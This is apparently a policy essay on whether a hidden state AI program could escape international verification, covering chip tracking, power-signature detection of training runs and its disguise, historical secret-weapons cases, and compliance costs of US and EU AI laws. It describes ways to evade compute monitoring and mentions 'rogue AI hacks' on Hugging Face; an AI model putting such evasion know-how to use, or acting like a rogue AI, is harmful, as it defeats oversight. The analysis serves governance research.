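Scher and Thiergart trust chip tracking more than searching for secret buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips and inspectors could follow each new chip from there. They think spotting sites might work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips. Chip tracking would start late, though, with millions of chips already in use. Smugglers have moved some of them, and a record of who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now.

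Power data can reveal how much computing a site might have done. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest turning a site's electricity use into an estimate of its operations. If 100,000 H100s each did $10^{15}$ operations a second for 90 days, they would do

$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 8 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, about 2,600 times as many as GPT-3 took. Real training runs get less than that out of their chips, so this is an upper limit. Economists have used the same kind of reasoning to question China's growth figures, by comparing them with the country's energy use. Wasil and colleagues warn that such rough measurements may catch only large violations.

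A power meter at the site can help distinguish training from other uses. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that only answer users' questions don't produce this rhythm. On simulated power data, the methods in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and at least 87% of the best-disguised runs over a day with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

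In small experiments, the best disguise also made the operator use 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. But nobody has yet tried the detection method on a real AI data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would trigger it. An inspectorate that metered 1,000 honest sites would get about one false alarm a day. The main limit is that inspectors can only meter sites they know about.

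Human sources can reveal a program that leaves no physical trace. Wasil and colleagues cite the American scheme that pays people to report financial fraud. In 2016 three insiders exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards for them. An engineer in an authoritarian state would take a far greater risk and might have nobody safe to tell.

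A secret is still harder to keep when many people know it. Suppose 1,000 people know, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 63% in the first year and 95% within three. If each person's chance is instead one in 10,000, the figures drop to about 10% and 26%. Nobody knows the actual chance for staff at a Chinese or Russian military laboratory, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear.

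A government could also scatter its chips over many small sites, and better methods for training across distant machines are making that more practical. This would make satellite searches and power data less useful for finding the program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that technicians would have to visit an enormous number of sites, and that some of those technicians would talk. MIRI's proposed treaty depends on this being right, but the point about numbers is sound, and scattered chips also train less efficiently.

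Spy agencies can intercept communications or break into computers, and they might learn things that photographs can't show, such as a program's goals and test results. Baker and colleagues count this as an established method that needs no permission from the other side. The public doesn't know how often it works, because agencies don't publish their failures and seldom publish their successes. Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to estimate the size at which it stops working. As with the American agencies' public assessment, what an agency finds may never reach the public.

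Inspections that countries agree to could settle questions that every other method leaves open. Inspectors can count chips against a list and install cameras, and Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin doing both immediately. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes placing auditors inside the labs. The auditors could review the experiment logs and the recordings of employees' screens and keystrokes that most AI companies already keep.

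But a government has to let the inspectors in, and it has good reasons to refuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) explains that an inspector who checks one training run may also learn how fast a country can expand its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret military work. Better analysis makes this worse because inspectors can infer more from the same data. The inspected country then offers less access, which leaves the other side with more doubt, so it asks for more access.

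Automatic checks could reduce the need for visiting inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up the human layers with little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

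*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more hopeful. It estimates that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. No such verification system exists yet, so neither estimate helps much in judging whether a program is hidden today.

### Easier to hide than a missile silo

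Believers in hidden programs got their best quotation from a frontier lab in June 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." They added that what goes into a training run has many other uses, and that the temptation to cheat is enormous because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. They thought even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, was much harder for AI than for other technologies.

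There is a good case that a program at the frontier could stay hidden. A missile silo stays in one place for decades and has one purpose, while a training run lasts a few months on chips that do other work before and after it. A government may not need a secret site. A run on 100,000 H100s would take up only about 7% of Colossus 2, and a satellite picture of a data centre that size would look the same whether or not the run was going on.

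Baker and colleagues say verifiers have two separate tasks, finding any hidden data centres and accounting for what the known ones are doing. Satellites and chip records help mainly with finding hidden data centres. To check the known ones, outsiders need meters, logs or people inside, and at present they have almost none of these in China. A country could therefore hide how good its models are far more easily than it could hide that it has a large AI program.

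Favaro and Clark left open the possibility of a joint pause, writing that none of what it would require was "necessarily impossible in principle". Their example was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked the removal of a whole class of missiles. But they worried that such arrangements had taken decades to build. They said they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks they understated the obstacles. He notes that they never mentioned China, and he considers a pause unenforceable unless somebody monitors the chip makers.

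Better algorithms make concealment easier every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that took 100,000 H100s to train would take about 11,000 two years later, drawing 14 MW. After three years it would take about 3,700 chips and 5 MW, a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the program could drop below that size sooner.

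That calculation holds the model's ability fixed, but the labs apply the same improvements to a growing stock of chips. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will be 16 times as large after two years. A hidden program that stayed at 100,000 chips would fall far behind even if it copied every new method, though it could still build what the labs can build today.

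A hidden program that is two years late isn't in the lead, but if today's models can help someone make a pathogen, a late copy can too. Better algorithms therefore support the secret-program argument more strongly when the fear is misuse of a particular dangerous ability than when it is a rival taking the lead.

Even a complete list of sites would leave outsiders unsure what the models could do. Daley describes compute as an indicator that governments can feasibly monitor, but compute is not the same as ability. Two programs with the same chips can produce very different models if one has better methods. Developers can also improve an existing model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which leaves no new training run to detect. A program that had stolen a lab's weights could skip the training run, though it would still need chips to use the model widely.

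Inspectors might also discover the cheating too late to prevent it, after a run has finished and somebody has copied the weights.

### How much should silence count?

No method of detection is certain, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. No instrument could have determined which number was right. Someone who reads that nobody has found a secret AI program also has to decide how much doubt to accept.

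The earlier formula for a search that finds nothing applies here too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret frontier-scale program exists, and a 30% chance that such a program would leave no public trace. If they find no trace, they should lower the 20% to about 7%.

If the program would leave no trace 90% of the time, the chance that it exists is still about 18%. The table also includes a middle case and a higher starting probability.

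| Chance that a program would leave no public trace | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
| 60% | 13% | 38% |
| 90% | 18% | 47% |

People who disagree about secret programs may therefore accept the same facts but put different figures in the first column. The right figure depends on the program. For a new site with several hundred thousand chips and thousands of workers, 30% seems closer to right than 90%, at least after a few years, but 90% may well be closer for a training run inside an already known data centre.

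Combining several weak search methods makes a secret program harder to hide. If three methods each missed a program 70% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only about 34% of the time. But a government that carefully hides one trace will probably hide the others carefully too, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 34% and 70%.

It is also rare for outsiders to have no evidence at all. More often they have an ambiguous hint, such as the guarded military complex in Beijing. Suppose such a hint would turn up 70% of the time if there were a secret program and 50% of the time if there were not, since armies guard many buildings. If the chance of a secret program was 20% before the hint, it would rise only to about 26%. Raising it much further would take evidence rarely found at an innocent site, such as a 130 MW power supply and rows of cooling units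 at a place whose purpose nobody will explain.

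## What happened when governments feared a secret rival before?

Governments have acted on doubts like these before, sometimes overestimating secret programs and sometimes underestimating them. US intelligence agencies badly overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and Iraqi weapons in 2002. But the Soviet Union did run a huge secret biological weapons program, and British and American government codebreakers were years ahead of the universities. The dispute over secret nuclear tests falls between these two groups of cases.

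### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the US bomber force on the ground.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected around mid-1961 |
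|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 missiles |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The June 1961 figure comes from a study reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The others come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which adds that even the last of them was somewhat high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that the United States was never behind.

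Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the forecast of 500 missiles to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. The US Air Force had expected about 500 bombers, partly because American observers had counted 28 at a Moscow air show. (Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past twice.) Then CIA analysts worked out from the bombers' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. Sputnik went up at about the same time, and the estimators replaced the forecast of 500 bombers with one of 500 missiles.

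The CIA had no firm evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs, but it decided that this did not show there was no deployment. That was reasonable while it could not search most of the country. However, it could track test flights, and by the summer of 1958 its scientists had noticed that the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs and then stopped for a while. The CIA kept its forecast anyway.

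The armed services read the same evidence differently. In 1960 the Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, expected about 50. Officers in the Air Force's bomber command gave briefings on missiles that the Russians were supposedly hiding in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the gap a hoax. The Soviet intercontinental missile (ICBM) worked, but it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The US intelligence estimate of September 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength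 and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), confirmed an earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Air Force still dissented from the estimate's conclusions about ICBMs.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their ICBMs until 1972, so the fear affected spending instead. The United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. According to the National Park Service, John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and then backed the new Minuteman missile as president. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a tape on which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later called the gap "a myth in the country that did great harm".

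### Secret nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and stopped testing while they talked. Critics feared that the Soviet Union would keep testing underground, where fallout would not reveal the explosions. The physicist Edward Teller compared the problem to policing smugglers, saying that "the bootlegger has a great advantage".

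*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes technical reasons to worry about hidden nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

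The number of confusable earthquakes turned out to be about zero. Part of the error lay in the formula that linked the size of a bomb to the strength of its signal. Seismologists then used

$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y,$$

where $m$ is the magnitude and $Y$ the explosive yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.75 therefore meant about 19 kilotons. At what became the main Soviet test site, the formula was closer to $m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$, so the same magnitude meant only about 2.5 kilotons. Outsiders would have been able to detect much smaller Soviet tests than they thought.

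Cavities did muffle explosions, though small experiments suggested by a factor lower than 300. They were also hard to build. American researchers, who didn't have to keep their work secret, planned one for a 100-ton explosion at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union secretly tested underground during the pause in nuclear testing. Fisk wrote in 1961, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, that US intelligence had no evidence of the Soviet Union trying to hide its tests completely. But it did use the pause to prepare. It openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and within 60 days had set off 30 explosions in the atmosphere, with more total power than all previous tests, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. An American panel concluded that much of the preliminary research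 had taken place during the pause. The US weapons laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable during that time, in case it looked like a plan to resume testing.

The critics were therefore wrong about how the cheating would happen but right that a pause could favour the less scrupulous side. With AI, too, a rival might really stop its training runs but use the pause to stockpile chips and improve its methods, then restart with an advantage.

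The Americans lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They compromised in 1963 on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but did not cover underground tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the treaty as a success for public health that also made underground testing routine. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

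By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, largely because the government had paid for better instruments during the dispute. But the chance of a full ban had passed. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The United States signed a complete ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 (Congressional Research Service, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*).

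### Soviet biological weapons, 1972 to 1992

President Nixon gave up the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons would deter an enemy from using germs. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat. Their suspicion grew after people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

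The officials were right, and the program was bigger than most had imagined. Soviet leaders had expanded it soon after signing the convention. One organisation, Biopreparat, employed roughly 30,000 people under cover of civilian drug and vaccine work. The anthrax had leaked from a military plant and killed at least 66 people.

The program stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992. If only 3,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood its purpose, and they kept quiet for 15 years before one senior insider talked, the rate was about one leak per 45,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people would have about a 6% chance of getting out within three years. One defection is a poor basis for a rate, and emigrants had passed on hints earlier, but the case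 suggests that a police state can keep a large project secret for much longer than a democracy could.

The United States kept its own ban, and in 1990 it made developing biological weapons a crime for private citizens too. The convention is still in force but still has no inspections. Governments spent years negotiating a system to check compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

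### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They had reason to be suspicious, because after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had found a much bigger nuclear program than Western agencies had expected, and Iraq had hidden its biological program until 1995.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the March 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no such stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991. Saddam Hussein wanted to revive some of this work once sanctions ended. He had also left some doubt about whether he had weapons, partly to deter Iran.

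United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles before the invasion cut their work short. American officials took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. In 2005 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had the weapons and dismissed evidence against this as deception, much as the missile estimators had explained away the missing missiles.

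The UN banned Iraq from having weapons of mass destruction and enforced the ban with inspections and sanctions. Together with the bombing of the 1990s, these measures had largely worked. The US and British governments did not believe they had worked, so they invaded, which ended the measures.

### Cryptography, from the 1970s to the 1990s

In the mid-1970s some American academics feared their own government was secretly ahead of them. IBM had designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA had worked with IBM on it. The academics suspected the agency had planted a weakness in the tables the cipher uses to scramble messages.

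The NSA was ahead, but it had not weakened the tables. In 1974 IBM's designers had found a powerful way to attack ciphers, and they had chosen the tables to resist it. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for uneven patterns in how the difference passes through the cipher, which give clues about the key. The NSA already knew the method, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990 as differential cryptanalysis, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

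The academics were right about another weakness, the publicly known length of the key. The NSA had pressed for a short key, and the final version allowed only $2^{56}$ keys, about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 a digital-rights group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find the right one by trial and error in under three days.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept secret the public-key encryption methods that its mathematicians had invented. In 1973 one of them, Clifford Cocks, worked out how to let anyone encrypt a message using the product of two large prime numbers, while only someone who knew the two primes could decrypt it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ had made little use of its four-year lead.

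DES remained the US standard for more than two decades despite the suspicions. The government held an open competition to replace it, partly because few people still trusted a cipher designed in secret. A Belgian design won in 2000.

### Does AI resemble missiles or mathematics?

The false or inflated fears about missiles and Iraq involved things that would have taken up space, and once outsiders could look properly, they found that most or all of them didn't exist. The hidden efforts that turned out to be real were much less conspicuous. GCHQ needed only a few mathematicians. Biopreparat needed factories, but a factory that grows anthrax can look a lot like one that makes vaccines. Outsiders can detect a program from its hardware only if they can see the hardware and can't easily explain it as something else.

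Training a frontier model is like building missiles in that it takes scarce equipment, a lot of power and a large site. It is like making biological weapons in that the same site has many innocent uses. The training method is the part most like mathematics. A small team could find a way to train models with far less compute and keep it secret, as IBM and the NSA did with their attack on ciphers. But a secret method is of little use without the equipment to run it. Clifford Cocks needed no equipment to find his encryption method, but it was too demanding for the computers of 1973, which is a main reason GCHQ hardly used it. A better training method needs chips and is more useful with more of them, so a country short of chips could hide the discovery and still be unable to exploit it fully.

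A secret method may also not stay exclusive for long. Academics caught up with GCHQ in four years and with the NSA's attack in about 16. Many more people work on AI today than worked on public cryptography in the 1970s, so the lead from a single discovery would probably be shorter, though AI labs publish less than those academics did.

This comparison suggests that a hidden program far ahead of the labs is less plausible than either a smaller one that has copied their models or learned to do more with fewer resources, or hidden progress at a known data centre.

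A rival's secrecy is also weaker evidence of its strength than people tend to assume. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about missiles he didn't have. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors on Soviet soil "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Saddam also had reasons to leave some doubt about his weapons. If China refused to let inspectors into its data centres, it could equally be hiding a strong program, a weak one or unrelated military secrets.

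Biological weapons are the hardest case for the argument that foreign cheating makes a ban at home pointless. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for nearly two decades, and the United States kept its ban even after it found out. The Soviet weapons never gave Moscow an advantage in a war. Because of the ban, the United States also had no offensive biological weapons plant that could leak anthrax into a nearby town, as the one in Sverdlovsk did.

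But the United States thought it could do without biological weapons because it still had nuclear ones. People who make the secret-program argument expect advanced AI to decide military and economic power, and a government is much less likely to keep a ban on something that valuable once it knows a rival is cheating. The biological weapons case therefore supports bans on particular dangerous uses of AI, which a country can give up with little loss, more than it supports a long slowdown of the whole field.

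### How much can five cases prove?

These five cases can't show how often fears of a secret rival prove right, because they are famous partly for how they ended. The list can't include a secret program that nobody ever exposed, which makes hidden programs look rarer than they are. Historians also rarely record fears that came to nothing, which has the opposite effect.

Choosing different cases would change the score. During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in the race for an atomic bomb, when it was far behind. But South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and revealed them only in 1993, after it had dismantled them.

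Even if the five cases were a random sample, finding two real secret programs among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 77% (a standard 95% interval). The cases are also not independent, since the Soviet Union was the suspected rival in three of them. The count of two depends on how the test-ban case is classified, because the secret tests apparently never happened but the secret preparations did.

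## How much do rules slow the labs down?

The delay depends on the rule. Most of the lab rules now in force require companies to publish documents and report accidents, which slows a frontier lab very little. Licensing could delay a lab by months, and a slowdown that applied only to American labs could erase their lead. Premise 3 of the secret-program argument, that lab rules slow the labs enough to matter, therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of rule.

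### What each rule asks of a lab

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the model for most American lab rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a tougher bill, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It covers companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have heavier duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it every year. They must also report publicly on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

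California's AI safety law gives a lab 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the danger is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that a violation can cost up to $1 million, but that is a small amount for a company that spends billions on chips.

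Each company writes its own plan, so SB 53 does not stop anyone from building anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as trusting the companies to design their safeguards while the state checks their claims. The checking is weak so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. These are serious criticisms of SB 53, but they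 also make it hard to argue that the law is holding the labs back.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers almost exactly the same companies as California's SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further in 2026 and required labs to have an outside auditor check their safety practices. Lawmakers in California and New York had both included outside evaluation in their drafts, then removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

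The European Union's AI Act is stricter. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a model.

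The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what the companies have since promised. By 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

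| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; tests and risk reduction for the most powerful | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
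| White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors, board review | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December |
| US government testing before release | Early access for government testers | Voluntary |
| Licensing | Permission before release | Proposed in the US; China reviews public chatbots |
| Slowdown | Slower gains in ability | Proposed only |

### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, an American blogger who supports AI safety laws, tried to put a price on the disclosure rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run the sort of tests that such laws envisage, and he put their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the bottom of that range, testing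 would add

$$\frac{\$25\ \text{million}}{\$25\ \text{billion}} = 0.1\%.$$

People at the labs told him that most of the cost would lie in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added about another 1% for what campaigners would probably ask for next, which was outside audits and chips that report their location. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China at the time. If rules made American training 2% more expensive, the ratio would fall to

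$$\frac{10}{1.02} \approx 9.8.$$

The arithmetic is right, but $25 billion looks high for a single training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's run at $41 million and quotes Amodei's forecast of about $1 billion for models in training in 2024 and roughly $10 billion for the next generation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a run at California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $100 million. The table keeps Alexander's costs fixed, at $25 million for the tests and $250 million for everything (1% of $25 billion), and varies the cost of the run.

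| Cost of the training run | Tests alone | All compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 25% |
| $100 million | 25% | 250% |

A 25% cost would cut the compute ratio from 10 to 8, which is no longer trivial. The bottom row is unrealistic, because no company would spend $250 million on paperwork for a $100 million model, and the heavier duties in California and New York don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A company just above that threshold could still find the cost significant, but it would not be leading the race. The table also overstates the burden on labs, because they can spread the expense over everything they train in a year.

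The compute ratio is also a poor measure of the lead. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, a tenfold advantage is worth about 20 months, close to Alexander's own figure of one to two years. Yet tests put the best Chinese models only about four to eight months behind. It is safer to convert the cost into time. If compliance adds a share $c$ to the cost of training, a lab on a fixed budget falls behind its old schedule by

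$$t = 6\log_2(1+c)\ \text{months}.$$

A lab that always spends 2% on compliance is about five days behind where it would have been, and the delay does not grow from year to year.

Alexander considered that his estimate might be ten times too low and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules at 10% each would double the cost of training and set the labs back six months, which is roughly their measured lead. He accepts that his conclusion therefore holds only while the rules are few and cheap.

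Alexander also compared lab rules with chip exports. He cites Institute for Progress calculations that selling advanced chips to China could shrink the American compute advantage from between ten and thirty times to about two. By the same formula, the United States would lose nearly 14 months if its advantage fell from ten times to two. Alexander suspects that safety rules might even help the United States, since SB 53 makes labs describe how they protect unreleased weights. That would matter a good deal if theft is a secret program's best way to catch up, although the protections that labs describe may not work.

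### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation fails even as a way to win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the idea that a country should put off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead. He says that three things must be true for this to make sense:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
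2. Rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race. (He calls this the "low drag" assumption, although it assumes that rules cause a lot of drag.)
3. Getting there first adds more to national security than hurried, lightly regulated development takes away.

Abiri points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models in a popular ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months, although the United States had far more compute and private investment. Ideas spread through published models, leaks and people changing jobs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. He also cites DeepSeek's reported $6 million training cost, but notes that developing the model probably cost much more.

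This is good evidence that leads in AI are short, but it is less clear that this helps Abiri's case. If a lead lasts only months, labs gain little by sacrificing safety for it, but a country that slows down alone will also lose its lead within months. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority were decisive, for example by allowing breakthroughs in defence. Many people who fear a Chinese lead believe it would be, because they expect powerful AI to speed up the development of even more powerful AI. He replies that rivals would soon get the same abilities, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the leader could use the interval to stop them.

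Abiri's evidence on how much rules slow the labs down is the weakest part of the article. IBM reported that common standards for tracing data cut 58% off the time it needed to clear outside data for use. But IBM sells tools for managing AI, and the figure doesn't cover training a frontier model. New firms that tried out products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator got to market 40% faster than under its normal approval process, but that doesn't show they were faster than firms that needed no approval. Abiri also presents, as early evidence on AI, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clearer rules, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

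He relies most on environmental rules. He cites a review of 58 studies as showing that such rules encourage innovation, and credits California's zero-emission mandate with Tesla's rise. But the mandate created customers for electric cars and let Tesla earn money by selling regulatory credits to other carmakers, whereas a safety report creates no demand for a better model. The mandate also applied to every large carmaker selling in California, including foreign ones. A secret foreign program sells nothing there, so a similar rule wouldn't reach it.

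Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year by one estimate, and small banks suffered most. He concludes that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. That is a fair reply to the claim that all oversight is ruinous, but it doesn't establish what any particular AI law costs.

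On the third assumption, he offers reasoning about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but little measurement. He usefully points out that the case for deregulation needs all three assumptions, so refuting the second would be enough to defeat it. For disclosure rules, Alexander's rough calculations refute the second assumption better than the Tesla example does.

### Small firms, conflicting laws and rules that grow

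The best evidence that AI rules are costly concerns companies that use AI, not the labs. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, describes a hiring tool that needs record-keeping and bias testing in California, impact assessments in Colorado and an audit in New York City, with key terms defined differently in each place. The article says compliance adds about 17% to spending on AI systems, a figure it attributes only to "industry estimates", and that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small firm nearly $16,000 a year.

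Alexander agrees that rules like Colorado's could hurt. He thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly weaker models into factories, drones and schools, so a law that makes American businesses afraid to use AI could do more damage than any law about training it. But that is an argument against rules on hiring tools. Even if the 17% applied to a frontier lab, the delay would be about six weeks.

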